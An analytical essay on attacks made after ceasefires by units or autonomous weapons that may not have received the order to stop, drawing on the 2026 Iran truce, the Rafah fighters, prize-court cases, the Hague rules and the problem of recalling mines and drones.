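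The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that Iranian drones hit the port of Duqm in Oman on 1 March, the second day of the war, and that one struck foreign workers' housing and injured a person. Oman had been mediating between Iran and the United States days before. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Al Jazeera that the attack "was not our choice". Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026) quotes him as saying that the units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were following general instructions given in advance.

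The choice of target supports his claim, since Iran had little to gain by bombing its own mediator. He also said this five weeks before the truce, so he can't have invented it to excuse a breach. But in the same answer he said the government had already told its forces to be careful about their targets, which means it could still reach at least some of those forces. The statement was also useful to Iran, because it let the foreign minister apologise to the neighbours while the drones kept flying.

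### The night of 7 April

President Donald Trump had threatened Iran with a huge bombing campaign unless it reached an agreement by the evening of 7 April. Just Security's *Early Edition* (2026) times his announcement of a two-week ceasefire at 6:32 p.m. in Washington, which was 2 a.m. in Tehran. According to Axios' *How Iran's supreme leader reached a truce with Trump* (2026), American forces got the order to stand down 15 minutes later.

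At least one American recall order seems to have reached a bomber mid-mission. A B-52 that took off on 7 April returned to RAF Fairford in England the next morning with its weapons still under its wings. TWZ's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026) cites a plane spotter for this and treats it as a sign that the ceasefire had cancelled the mission.

Iran's order took longer. About two hours after Trump's announcement, state television read out an instruction from the new supreme leader, Khamenei's son Mojtaba, for all military units to cease fire. Iran International's *Iran's supreme leader orders all military units to cease fire* (2026) quotes the broadcast as adding that this was "not the end of the war".

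| Greenwich time | Event | Time since the announcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 April, 22:32 | Trump announces the ceasefire | 0 |
| 22:47 | American forces get the order to stand down | 15 min |
| 8 April, about 00:30 | Iranian television reads the order to cease fire | 2 h |
| from 05:00 | More than two dozen drones attack Kuwait | 6 h 30 min |
| about 10:00 | A drone hits a pumping station on a Saudi oil pipeline | 11 h 30 min |
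| 12:31 | US defense secretary Pete Hegseth recommends a carrier pigeon | 14 h |

Israel's military issued three missile warnings in quick succession moments after Trump's announcement, according to Malay Mail's *Israel issues multiple missile warnings after Iran fires toward territory* (2026). Bomblets from one missile injured a 12-year-old boy and two teenagers in the southern town of Tel Sheva. It is hard to infer intent from these launches. A ballistic missile takes only minutes to fly from Iran to Israel, but Tehran did not broadcast its order for another two hours, so some crews may have fired before anyone told them anything.

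The later attacks are harder to excuse. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S., Israel and Iran agree to a two-week ceasefire* (2026) reports that Iran's fire stopped for a time, then seemed to restart. Iranian state television said an oil refinery on Lavan Island had been attacked, but not by whom. Shortly afterwards the United Arab Emirates was firing at incoming missiles, and a wave of drones severely damaged three power and desalination plants in Kuwait. In the early afternoon a drone hit the Saudi pipeline that carries crude oil to the Red Sea, bypassing the Strait of Hormuz.

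### Counting the launches

*Operations Epic Fury and Roaring Lion* (Cicurel, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) counts 155 missiles and drones that Iran fired on 8 April after the ceasefire had begun, and 14 more drones on 9 April. For comparison with the days before, the table adds up the missiles and drones that the armed forces of three Gulf states reported engaging, as listed in Long War Journal's *Despite ceasefire, Iran and its militias continue attacking regional states* (2026).

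| Date | UAE | Kuwait | Bahrain | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 April | 45 | 15 | 12 | 72 |
| 3 April | 69 | 35 | 16 | 120 |
| 4 April | 79 | 27 | 8 | 114 |
| 5 April | 60 | 44 | 13 | 117 |
| 6 April | 33 | 62 | 2 | 97 |
| 7 April | 12 | 17 | 9 | 38 |
| 8 April | 52 | 46 | 37 | 135 |

These are minimum figures, because governments reported some attacks without giving a number. The last row may include launches from the first two hours or so of 8 April, before the announcement. Even so, the first day of the ceasefire was the heaviest of the week in these three countries.

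If isolated units had carried on fighting, the fire should have stayed near its usual level and then declined as the news spread. A lull followed by the week's peak looks more like a decision. But units could have produced the same peak without a new order or a deliberate breach if they had advance instructions to fire heavily once Trump's deadline passed.

The end is easier to date. Early on 9 April, CNN's *Early Start with Rahel Solomon* (2026) reported no strikes anywhere in the Gulf for the first time since the war began. Bahrain and Kuwait each reported seven drones that day, so this was slightly premature. But Morrison, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), who write daily updates for the Institute for the Study of War, found that Iran, Israel and the United States had stopped firing at one another on 8 April. Iran and Israel next exchanged missiles two months later, according to Michigan Public's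 *Israel and Iran exchange missile fire threatening Middle East truce* (2026). By August, the Institute was describing the war between Iran and the United States as resumed (ISW, 2026).

### Who said the order was late?

TWZ reports that Iran warned on 7 April that word of the ceasefire would take time to reach its units. But Axios' *U.S. AND IRAN AGREE TO 2-WEEK CEASEFIRE* (2026) attributes the same warning to an American defense official, who said that the order might take time to reach the lower ranks of the Guards. Iran may have given the warning as well. If it did not, the American official offered an excuse for Iranian delays before Iran had asked for one.

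Hegseth did so again the next morning. When a reporter asked whether the United States was giving Iran a "grace period", he answered that Iran would be wise to "get the carrier pigeon to their troops out in remote locations", according to CNN's transcript (2026). He said that ceasefires sometimes take time to take hold and that the United States was watching. Hegseth was improvising his grace period, unlike the negotiators at Ghent, and neither the Iranians nor the Gulf states could know when it would end.

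Hegseth may have been right about the troops. Earlier in the same briefing, according to CNN's transcript, he said that Iranian units "can't really talk and coordinate", and General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said American forces had destroyed more than 2,000 command-and-control nodes. If so, they had also destroyed many of the links that a recall order would need. But Hegseth had reasons to favour this explanation whether or not he believed it. It was also a boast about the bombing, and calling the attacks deliberate would have put him under pressure to resume a war he had just declared won.

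### Last blows and disputed terms

In April Iran described the attacks as retaliation for American and Israeli strikes, including the one on the refinery, according to Axios' *Iran ceasefire clouded by confusion, contradictions* (2026). An American official denied that either country had hit the refinery. Iran mostly did not plead ignorance. On the same day the commanders of the Guards' aerospace and naval forces said of their enemies in a joint message that "they experienced it today", as quoted in Lokmat Times' *Hands on the trigger* (2026). Officers who boast of an attack are not claiming to have lost control of the men who made it, but they might rather take credit for an attack they had not ordered than admit that they couldn't stop it.

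The targets also suggest a plan. *United behind the ceasefire even as divisions loom* (2026), by the conflict-data organization ACLED, calls the strikes of 8 April the largest coordinated attack on oil infrastructure since the war began. They hit several parts of the Saudi network and cut the country's production by 600,000 barrels a day. ACLED thinks Iran was making a final attempt to extend the ceasefire to the whole region, especially Lebanon. Provincial commands that could not talk to one another would have struggled to hit these targets on the same day, unless they were all working from an older target list.

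The parties also disagreed about the truce's terms. Pakistan, the mediator, said the truce covered Lebanon. Israel said it did not, and struck more than 100 targets there within ten minutes on 8 April. Vice President JD Vance attributed the disagreement to a "legitimate misunderstanding". *The cease-fire that wasn't* (Weissert, 2026) says the two sides never really agreed to the same terms.

Iran had also accepted the ceasefire only on condition that attacks on it stopped. Israel carried out some further strikes before it paused, and people in Ahvaz, Bushehr, Karaj and Shiraz reported explosions after the truce should have begun. So a Guards officer with a working radio could have heard the order, then heard a bomb, and decided that the condition had not been met. The Kuwaitis would have seen his drones as a breach, even though he thought he was responding to one. Clearer ceasefire terms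 might have stopped him, but better communications would not have.

He could also simply have disobeyed. DW describes hard-liners inside the regime who may see more use in confrontation than in compromise.

Cicurel and colleagues think both explanations are partly true. Tehran may have been unable to stop every launch at once, but it also had an incentive to let some fire continue, to influence the talks. Beth Sanner, a former American intelligence official, said much the same on CNN while the attacks were going on. A government in this position can let a breach happen without ordering one, by delaying the recall, and the real delays in its communications will hide the delay it adds.

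It is unclear whether the first missiles fired at Israel resulted from a late order or a deliberate breach. The heavy fire at Gulf oil and power plants later on 8 April was probably mostly deliberate, since Iran gave reasons for it. The 14 drones of 9 April are the strongest case for a late order, because they were few and came after the rest of Iran's forces had stopped firing.

Iran's explanations do not help an enemy much in telling the two apart. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that when the June 2025 war ended, Israel said it had intercepted two Iranian missiles after the truce, and Iran's military denied firing. In less than a year, Iranian officials variously denied awkward attacks, blamed them on isolated units and called them retaliation. Each explanation may have been true at the time, but an enemy who has heard all three will not give much weight to the next.

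### The fighters under Rafah

In Gaza, the side suspected of a breach made the claim itself. When the ceasefire took effect on 10 October 2025, Israeli troops held Rafah, the territory's southernmost city, and Hamas fighters were still in tunnels under it. Two Israeli soldiers died there on 19 October when, according to the Israeli army, militants fired an anti-tank missile and guns at its troops.

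Hamas's armed wing replied that it was keeping to the ceasefire and knew of no clashes in Rafah. It said that it had lost contact with its remaining groups there in March, when Israel resumed the war after an earlier truce, and that it did not know whether the men were still alive.

Israel held Hamas responsible anyway. It struck dozens of targets across Gaza that day, killing more than 40 people, according to Gaza's health officials. It then said it would return to the ceasefire. Trump suggested that Hamas's leaders might not have been involved. On 28 October an attack in Rafah killed another Israeli soldier, and Hamas again denied involvement. Israel, which was also accusing Hamas of cheating over the return of dead hostages, responded with strikes that killed 104 people, including 46 children, according to Gaza's health ministry.

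Hamas's claim that it had no contact with the fighters was plausible, because they were behind Israeli lines in a ruined city and Hamas could not easily send anyone to them. But Hamas made the claim only after an attack that it needed to explain. Israel's public broadcaster, Kan, reported that the fighters were in contact with Hamas. If Hamas was in touch with them before 19 October, its statement was false, but if it reached them only afterwards, the statement could have been true when Hamas made it.

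Contact also would not show what the fighters intended. Israeli troops were destroying tunnels in the area, and fighters who knew about the ceasefire might still have shot at soldiers who were about to find them.

In November mediators tried to get the trapped men out, about 200 of them by most estimates. Egypt proposed that they hand over their weapons and reveal their tunnels in return for safe passage, and American officials hoped this would be a trial run for disarming Hamas as a whole. Israel wanted them to surrender, and Hamas said they would not. By the end of the month there was still no agreement, and the Israeli army said it had killed more than 40 of the men. It had captured others.

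These talks made Hamas's claim look weaker, because it is odd to bargain over the weapons of men you cannot reach. But the claim could still be true, since Hamas could have counted on the mediators or Israeli loudspeakers to relay whatever it agreed to.

### Why the claim is cheap

A government can say it lost contact with a unit whether or not it did. Suppose ten attacks break ceasefires, four because the unit had not heard of the ceasefire and six on purpose, and all ten governments say they had lost contact. The enemy learns nothing from the claim, because the chance that it is true is still 40%.

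Now suppose the enemy asks each government for the missing unit's last known position and the frequencies it listens on, so that someone else can deliver the news. Suppose three of the four honest governments and one of the six liars agree. Then 75% of the governments that agree are honest, compared with 17% (one of six) of those that refuse. The numbers are invented, but the request separates the two groups because a liar usually has more to lose by granting it. It would have worked badly in Rafah, where even an honest Hamas would probably have refused, because it could hardly tell Israel where its men were hiding while Israel was hunting them.

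The enemy has to choose between restraint and reprisal. If it lets the attack pass, the other side may learn that it can avoid reprisals by claiming lost contact, and may put less effort into restoring contact. The best argument for retaliating every time is that a government will try harder to recall its lost units if it expects to be punished for their attacks. But if the units really are out of contact, the government can do little about them in the next few hours, and the reprisal hits people who could not have prevented the attack. It may also convince the lost unit that the war is still on. Onoda took the police shooting that killed Kozuka as proof that the war was continuing.

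Striking back at only the launcher or squad that fired avoids some of this problem, because it stops the attack whatever the reason for it. Israel instead struck across Gaza after the Rafah attacks. The United States held its fire on 8 April, though restraint was easier for it than for Kuwait. Legal responsibility for the attack is a separate question, and neither side can wait for a court to settle it.

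### Evidence that could separate the two

The best evidence would be the order itself. An order to fire sent after the ceasefire began rules out ignorance, and a captured radio log with no messages since March would support a claim like the one Hamas made. Intelligence services may have such evidence but be unable to publish it without revealing how they got it. Prisoners can also say what they had heard, though Temple's muddled affidavit about the Shenandoah shows the risk of relying on a single witness.

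An enemy that hasn't seen the order can look at what the unit reacts to. A unit that retaliates for a refinery that burned after the truce is getting news from somewhere, and may well have heard about the truce too. The enemy can also look at who else stopped. Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, reportedly held its fire early on 8 April, within hours of the announcement, and allied militias in Iraq announced a two-week halt the same day. If word reached them that quickly, it should have reached most of the Guards, although a cut cable can still isolate a battery.

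An openly broadcast recall is useful because the enemy can hear it and note the time. When Iranian television read out Khamenei's order, everyone could tell he had given it by about half past midnight Greenwich time. But the broadcast could not rule out another order sent in private. When Taniguchi read Onoda his order, Onoda suspected there was another, private one.

A side can do most for its credibility by telling the enemy, before anything goes wrong, where its orders will arrive late. Tokyo gave MacArthur its timetable for the ceasefire order in August 1945, so an attack on Luzon on the tenth day could have been believed to result from a late order, but an attack near Tokyo on the fifth day could not. Iran could have given Pakistan a similar list of provinces on 7 April. But it would have had to trust the Americans not to use the list, which would also have shown them which units could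 not call for help.

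## Who is responsible for an attack made in ignorance of a ceasefire?

A state is normally responsible if its forces attack after a ceasefire has taken effect, even if nobody had told them about it. The soldiers are usually not to blame for attacks they make before they receive official notice. Courts have been less consistent on the separate question of who pays for the damage.

A government can be responsible for an attack even when the soldiers who carried it out are not. In the invented patrol example, the ambush team destroyed a truck at 19:50, almost eight hours after an immediate ceasefire. The team had done nothing wrong, because the runner had not yet reached it with the news. But its government had broken the agreement and probably owed the other side for the truck.

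### Official notice

Under Article 139 of the *Lieber Code* of 1863, an armistice binds the two sides from the agreed day, but officers are responsible only from the day they receive "official information of its existence". Bathurst had used almost the same words in 1814, when he told Pakenham to fight on until he had official information of ratification. Francis Lieber, a professor at Columbia College in New York, drafted the code during the American Civil War as the first attempt to codify the laws of war. It bound only American forces, but it strongly influenced later codes.

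Article 146 of Lieber's code also protected soldiers captured while breaking an armistice. They remained prisoners of war, and only the officer who had ordered the violation was responsible for it. The highest authority on the injured side could demand redress. If one side clearly broke the armistice, the other no longer had to observe it.

The Hague Regulations of 1907, which are still in force, deal with armistices in six articles:

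| Article | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| 36 | An armistice suspends military operations. If it has no fixed length, either side may resume fighting after giving the agreed warning. |
| 37 | It may be general or cover only certain forces in a certain area. |
| 38 | The parties must notify the authorities and the troops officially and in good time. Fighting stops on notification or on a date they fix. |
| 39 | The parties decide what contact to allow with and among the inhabitants. |
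| 40 | After a serious violation the other side may denounce the armistice and, in urgent cases, resume fighting at once. |
| 41 | If private persons break it on their own initiative, the other side may demand only their punishment and, if necessary, compensation. |

Article 38 leaves some doubt about a unit that learns of a ceasefire late. If the parties fixed a date, fighting must stop then, whether or not every unit has heard. If they fixed none, fighting stops on notification, so a unit that has not been notified could argue that the suspension does not yet apply to it. Its government might then be at fault only for failing to notify it in good time.

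The convention these regulations belong to makes a state responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces", with no exception for ignorance. So a government in Iran's position in April 2026 could not escape responsibility by proving that a missile battery had lost contact. Such proof might still help it save the ceasefire, since Article 40 lets the other side end it only after a serious violation. The article does not define "serious", though, and a side that has been attacked will probably interpret the word broadly.

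American military lawyers also judge commanders by what they could have known. The Department of Defense's Law of War Manual, as updated in 2023, describes wartime decisions as resting on "good-faith assessments of the information available at the time". An officer who attacks because no message has reached him would normally meet that standard. He would not meet it if he had left his radio off because he suspected a recall order was coming, since he would be avoiding the information rather than assessing it.

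### The destruction of the Mentor

Courts worked out the rules on compensation mostly in disputes over ships. The American jurist James Kent summarised them in his lecture *Of Truces, Passports, and Treaties of Peace*. A truce binds the two states when they conclude it, but individuals are not personally responsible for breaking it until they have "actual or constructive notice". Constructive notice means that a court treats someone as knowing whether or not he does, for example because the time allowed for news to arrive has run out. Even when individuals are not responsible, the government must return any ships its forces capture after the date of a general truce.

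Kent applied similar rules to peace treaties. A treaty normally binds from the day it is signed, and later ratification takes effect from that day. Under this default, Madison's ratification of the Treaty of Ghent in February 1815 would have meant that the battle of New Orleans, which had ended five weeks earlier, was fought in peacetime. The treaty's ratification clause prevented this.

The case of the Mentor shows how hard it could be to collect compensation. British warships took and destroyed this American ship off Delaware Bay in 1783, after hostilities had ceased but before either side there knew it. The owner sought damages in the English High Court of Admiralty from the man who had destroyed the ship, and lost. About ten years later, in 1799, he sued the admiral who had commanded the British squadron on that station.

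The judge, Sir William Scott, rejected this claim too. The admiral had been thirty leagues (roughly a hundred miles) away and had known nothing about the incident. Scott found no case in which a prize court had imposed such "remote and consequential responsibility". The injured owner had to seek compensation from the actual wrongdoer, who might then have a claim against someone else.

Scott also thought that an officer who acted in ignorance of the peace would still have to pay, but that "his own government must protect him and save him harmless", meaning cover his loss. This is sensible because the cost falls on the government, the only party that could have sent the news sooner. Kent agreed that governments should use due diligence to announce a peace and should indemnify subjects who break it unknowingly.

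But the owner of the Mentor had already sued the wrongdoer and lost, so he had now failed against both men. Kent remarked that the owner should have appealed the earlier decision if it was wrong. Kent could reconcile the two rulings only by supposing that prize courts had wide discretion and followed no fixed rule.

Courts could settle ownership more easily than damages. In April 1815 a court at Halifax considered a British merchant ship that an American privateer had captured before the peace took effect and a British cruiser had retaken afterwards, much as in the case of the Hercules. The court held the recapture unlawful even though the cruiser's crew had not known about the peace. Because the ship still existed, the court could undo the recapture without blaming anyone. Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, thought that a government had to restore what its forces had captured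 only if they had not destroyed it. On his view, neither the Mentor's owner nor the owners of anything an autonomous weapon blew up would have a claim.

### Does the enemy's word count as notice?

In 1801 the French privateer Bellona captured the British ship Swineherd in the Indian Ocean. France and Britain had already signed preliminary articles of peace, and the French crew had received repeated news of the British king's proclamation announcing them. But the five months that the treaty allowed for news to reach those waters had not yet passed. The Council of Prizes in Paris upheld the capture in 1803 because no French authority had confirmed the proclamation.

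Kent preferred the opposite rule, that a capture is void if the captor already knew of the peace, even if the time limit has not passed. He reasoned that if a court can presume a captain knows of a peace because a date has passed, it should certainly count the captain's actual knowledge. His rule does not settle how a captain must learn of the peace, which was the main issue in the Swineherd case. If the enemy's word were enough, any merchant captain could save his ship with a forged proclamation, but if it never counts, a captain like Warrington can ignore good evidence until someone from his own side arrives.

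The French ruling suits a cut-off unit that wants to obey only its own government. It suits an autonomous weapon even better, because the weapon's designers will want it to reject every message the enemy could have written. But then even a genuine warning from the enemy cannot stop it.

### Who is to blame when the attacker is a machine?

If an autonomous weapon attacks during a ceasefire, the state that launched it has broken the agreement, just as if a crew had fired. The machine has no knowledge that could excuse it, and punishing it would be useless, so the remaining question is whether to blame the people who launched it, set its limits or could have stopped it.

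Suppose a navy lays a torpedo-launching mine in a strait on 1 March and sets it to attack enemy submarines for 60 days. On 20 March the two governments sign a ceasefire that takes effect at once. On 25 March the mine sinks a submarine.

| Person | Decision | When this person is to blame |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Captain who laid the mine | Carried out a lawful order during the war | Hardly ever |
| Staff officer who set its limits | Chose 60 days | If a shorter period would have done the job and a ceasefire already looked likely |
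| Fleet commander | Learned of the ceasefire on 20 March | If he could have recalled the mine or had someone warn the enemy, and did neither |
| Minister who signed | Agreed to an immediate stop | If he knew the mine would keep attacking, or never asked |

The fleet commander has the most to explain. He had official notice of the ceasefire five days before the attack, and he knew, or should have known, that the mine was there. An admiral with a ship at sea could pass on the news and leave the rest to its captain, but a mine has no captain. Scott refused to hold a distant admiral liable in place of the man who had done the damage. That reasoning protects the fleet commander less, because he knew of the ceasefire and there is no one at the scene to sue instead.

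A criminal court may still find nobody to convict. In her 2016 article *War Torts*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof pointed out that an autonomous weapon can do something that looks like a war crime even though nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. She proposed holding the state liable for serious violations of the laws of war in such cases. It is uncertain whether sinking a warship during a ceasefire would qualify, since her main examples involve civilian victims.

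Proof is another difficulty. A court can ask a soldier what he had heard, but Leys thinks it is close to impossible to establish what an advanced AI system "believed" when it fired. He therefore expects courts to apply an objective test to claims of self-defence and ask only whether the threat was real. He also expects this to encourage states to build weapons that record what they observe, because a state must prove its claim of self-defence. But a drone such as the Harpy destroys itself when it hits its target, so its records are lost unless another unit has a copy.

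A ceasefire case needs simpler evidence. Headquarters records would show when the commander learned of the ceasefire and whether he sent a recall order. They could not show whether the weapon received the order, so its designers would need to build it to confirm receipt.

### A new war or a broken truce?

Lawyers also disagree about which body of law applies to such an attack. Leys puts it under the law on resorting to force (*jus ad bellum*), which applies whenever there is no fighting, even if it stopped only recently. States may then use force only in self-defence or with authorisation from the UN Security Council. The mine in the strait would be acting in self-defence only if an attack were imminent or already under way, and a submarine passing through is not attacking or about to attack.

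Crootof suggested to Leys that the problem might belong to the law on ending war (*jus post bellum*). Leys replied that this field has mostly developed around what a major power and other states owe the people of an occupied country. He thought it had little to offer when two militaries of similar strength clash during a ceasefire, though he agreed that it would matter if autonomous weapons policed a country after a war. In 2020 he had found only two papers that seriously discussed how autonomous weapons affect the law on resorting to force. The position papers that the United States, Russia and China had submitted to the UN expert group did not address the question.

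Leys's answer is convincing for an attack after a peace treaty, such as the Hornet's on the Penguin in 1815, but less so for one after a ceasefire, which is his own example. A ceasefire only suspends a war, and Lieber wrote that an armistice is "not a partial or a temporary peace". If the war is still on, the mine's attack breaks an agreement within it rather than starting a new war. Kent took the middle view that a general truce for a long or indefinite time amounts to a temporary peace. On that view, a mine that fired after five quiet years would fit Leys's category better than one that fired after five days.

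The state that launched the mine is responsible either way, but which body of law applies affects what the victim may do. Under the Hague rules, the victim may denounce the armistice if the violation is serious. Under the law on resorting to force, it may claim that it has suffered a new armed attack and use necessary force to defend itself. Leys adds that people who see themselves as victims of unlawful violence are more likely to want war, so even a legal label that no court ever tests could affect whether the ceasefire survives.

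### Is it wrong to launch a weapon that nobody can recall?

One can argue that the state fails long before the attack. Article 38 obliges it to notify its troops of a ceasefire in good time, and it cannot do this if it has replaced them with a machine that cannot receive messages. When it later signs a ceasefire, it promises to stop fighting while knowing that one of its weapons may not stop.

The state could plead that it had no way to stop the weapon. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, recognises such a plea in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, unless the state caused the situation or accepted the risk of it. The strength of the plea therefore depends on why the weapon was out of contact. Leys allows for a link cut "by accident, attack, or design". The plea would be very weak if a navy had left out a receiver to make its mine harder to find, and stronger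 if an unforeseeable accident had destroyed a working receiver. If the enemy kept jamming the link after the ceasefire began, it would have contributed to its own loss, which can reduce the compensation under the Commission's articles.

Defenders of such weapons reply that militaries have long used missiles and mines they cannot recall. An artillery crew cannot call back a shell, and nobody accuses it of a breach for firing a few seconds before a ceasefire begins. Navies have laid mines for well over a century without any way to switch them off, and states have responded with rules on how to use and clear them. They add that Article 38 concerns notifying troops, and that mines are not troops.

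This reply shows that launching a weapon that can't be recalled is not unlawful in itself. But negotiators can ignore a shell because it lands within a minute or two, while the mine in the strait still has 41 days left when they sign. Kent described grace periods, like those in the Ghent treaty, as the usual remedy for slow news. A government could arrange one for a weapon by declaring before it signs that the ceasefire will not cover the strait until 30 April. An enemy who accepts that term and sends a submarine through on 25 March takes a known risk. If the government instead signs an immediate ceasefire without disclosing the mine, it can't blame the breach on slow news, because it knew about both the mine and the ceasefire.

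## Can a recall order reach an autonomous weapon that is out of contact?

A recall order can reach an autonomous weapon that has a working receiver within range of a signal, but commanders may never learn whether the order arrived. Many attack drones in Ukraine now fly on to the target when they lose their link to the operator. Almost no radio signals can reach a mine on a deep seabed.

A machine is easier to recall than a crew in one way, because it obeys a valid order at once. Onoda explained away leaflets and broadcasts for 29 years, and pride or fear of punishment can also keep people fighting. But a crew can learn of peace by accident. Waddell stopped because of newspapers on a passing merchant ship, and Martín Cerezo because of a news item about a friend, neither of which a headquarters had sent as a recall. A recall order for a machine has to come through a channel its designers built,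 because the machine does not read newspapers or notice that the fighting around it has stopped.

Designers could add other cues. For example, a mine might count passing merchant ships and hold fire once normal traffic returned. But an enemy could then disarm it by sending a few freighters past.

### What doubt did aboard B-59

On 27 October 1962, the Soviet submarine B-59 was near Cuba with one nuclear torpedo on board and no link to Moscow. Vasili Arkhipov's judgment on board helped prevent an attack, but the case also shows how much luck that may take. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, Arkhipov recalled that the crews followed the crisis through snatches of American public radio. They gathered that things were tense, but learned only back at base that there had nearly been a war.

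Leys tells the best-known version, in which Arkhipov refused to give consent that the rules required. Witnesses give different accounts. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio interception team, says the crisis happened under water in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. American ships had been dropping depth charges for hours, the temperature was above 45°C and men were fainting. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach the General Staff. He ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready and shouted that maybe the war had already started. Then he consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface.

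The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington, places the most dangerous moment after B-59 had surfaced that night. Savitsky climbed the conning tower into searchlights and cannon fire from American aircraft. He thought they were attacking and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the torpedo officer. The surviving evidence for this account is second-hand, since none of the men who reported Savitsky's order had been on the tower. In his own talk, Arkhipov mentioned neither the nuclear torpedo nor his part in these events.

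The captain's instructions let him use conventional weapons without an order from Moscow only if someone attacked the submarine. So he had to judge whether gunfire close to the hull was an attack, and after a few minutes it was clear the shells were going past. A machine would have applied its programmers' definition of an attack, and they might not have thought of warning shots.

But Savitsky was human too, and a machine would not have been exhausted, half-blinded or furious as he was. A second man's doubt helped because he read the situation differently and had time to say so, partly because a blocked stairway caused a delay. The Soviet navy also formally required two other officers to confirm a launch, according to the National Security Archive. Designers could copy this by requiring two systems to agree before a weapon fires, though two copies of the same software would probably make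 the same mistake.

### How long a weapon stays dangerous

A recall matters more the longer a weapon can keep attacking after launch. The drone figures in this table come from robotics.press's *Drone Conflict Assessment* (2026), and the other entries are rough.

| Weapon | How long it can still attack | Could a recall reach it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Submunitions from a cluster bomb | Seconds | No |
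| Ballistic missile | Minutes | Usually not |
| Switchblade 600 drone | About 40 minutes | Yes, while its link works |
| Phoenix Ghost drone | Six hours or more | Yes, while its link works |
| Uncrewed submarine | Days to months | When it is near the surface |
| Torpedo-launching mine | Months | Only with special equipment |

Both drones in the table are loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then crash into it. *Networking the Shahed* (Hinz, 2026) explains that loitering munitions normally have a link that lets an operator control them. Drones like the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, by contrast, traditionally fly automatically to a target that the crew sets before launch. They do not choose targets, so they are not autonomous weapons in the usual sense, but a crew that hears of a ceasefire after launching one may have no way to call it back.

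Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, argues against requiring that a human be able to stop every weapon at every step. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, he gives the example of a bomb that releases 40 submunitions, each of which finds its own armoured vehicle within seconds. Supervising them would take 40 operators. He warns that such a requirement might drive commanders back to unguided bombs, which could kill more civilians.

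His argument is convincing for weapons that act for seconds, but weaker for those that search for longer. The Pentagon developed and successfully tested the LOCAAS, a small weapon that could fly up to 70 miles and then hunt for missile launchers across 62 square miles. It never fielded the weapon, because leaders worried about unintended attacks, especially on longer missions or over larger areas. Work writes that a data link could have solved the problem, but it would have added cost and given an enemy something new to attack.

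### Leys's mine and his switch

Leys gives the example of a CAPTOR mine that attacks an enemy warship because it has not received news of the ceasefire. The attack could wreck the peace talks and destroy the credibility of one side's promise to hold its fire.

According to CNAS, the mine's sonar ignored surface ships, so the warship would have to be a submarine. Work calls the risk of an unintended attack by a CAPTOR extremely low, since there is no civilian traffic under water and friendly submarines would know where the minefields were. But he considers only mistakes about the target. After a ceasefire, sinking even a correctly identified enemy submarine would be wrong, so better sensors would not solve Leys's problem.

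Leys proposes a "jus ad bellum switch", named after the law on resorting to force. Telling a weapon whether the war is still on takes very little bandwidth, unlike steering it by remote control. In his example, a country at war in the South China Sea has lost its satellites but can still send very low frequency (VLF) radio signals to its uncrewed submarines. While hostilities continue, a submarine may torpedo an enemy destroyer it comes across. Once it receives a signal that hostilities have ceased, it may fire only in self-defence against an immediate threat. For weapons that no signal can reach, he would add a 72-hour timer.

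The idea is sound, but VLF suits it less well than Leys suggests. He expects the submarine to use the same system to report an enemy attack, but the link runs only from shore to sea. The American stations listed in FAS's *Very Low Frequency (VLF)*, a page from the late 1990s, transmit at 100 to 1,000 kilowatts and need enormous antennas that no submarine could carry. VLF waves reach "only tens of feet" into seawater, according to the U.S. Navy's *Extremely Low Frequency Transmitter Site* (2001). Leys's uncrewed submarines could come up to listen, but his mine, anchored in deep water, would receive nothing unless it had an antenna near the surface.

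A simple yes or no would also be too little for many ceasefires, because the order would have to specify which enemy and which area the ceasefire covered. In April 2026, for example, the parties disagreed about whether the truce with Iran covered Lebanon. A few extra bits could specify the enemy and area by selecting one of several sets of instructions that the navy had loaded before launch.

### Channels for a recall

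| Channel | Where it works | Speed or delay | Can the weapon reply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VLF broadcast | Down to tens of feet under water | 50 bits per second on each channel | No |
| Extremely low frequency (ELF) broadcast | Down to hundreds of feet | 0.03 bits per second in an early test | No |
| Underwater sound | Up to about 28 km from the sender | About 19 seconds to travel 28 km | Yes, if it has a transmitter |
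| Relay by other drones | Wherever a relay can get within range | The time a relay needs to get there | Usually |
| Scheduled check-in | In the air or near the sea surface | Up to the full time between check-ins | Yes |

A weapon can receive a broadcast without transmitting anything that would reveal its position. But a slow broadcast can carry only a few messages at a time, so a recall might have to wait. FAS describes the American VLF broadcast as a continuous sequence of messages, in order of priority, that normally lasts two hours. A recall at the end of that sequence would come far too late for a drone that can fly for only 40 minutes, but soon enough for most uncrewed submarines. Headquarters could move the recall to the front and repeat it.

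ELF radio goes deeper but is much slower. The U.S. Navy used 76-hertz transmitters in Wisconsin and Michigan to reach submarines at depth until it shut them down in 2004. Lincoln Laboratory, which helped develop the system, tested an early version on a submerged submarine in the North Atlantic at 0.03 bits per second, or about one bit every 33 seconds. Arms Control Wonk (2006) reports that government science advisers called such a system a "bell ringer", and that the finished version sent three-letter codes. Such a short signal might be enough to recall a weapon that already stored instructions for what to do next. The Naval Submarine League has published a proposal for a new kind of ELF transmitter that could control mines and uncrewed underwater vehicles in real time.

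Sound also travels well under water, and in 2017 NATO approved a common standard for using it to send data up to 28 km. A ship could use this standard to switch off a mine if the crew knew roughly where the mine was and the mine had a suitable receiver.

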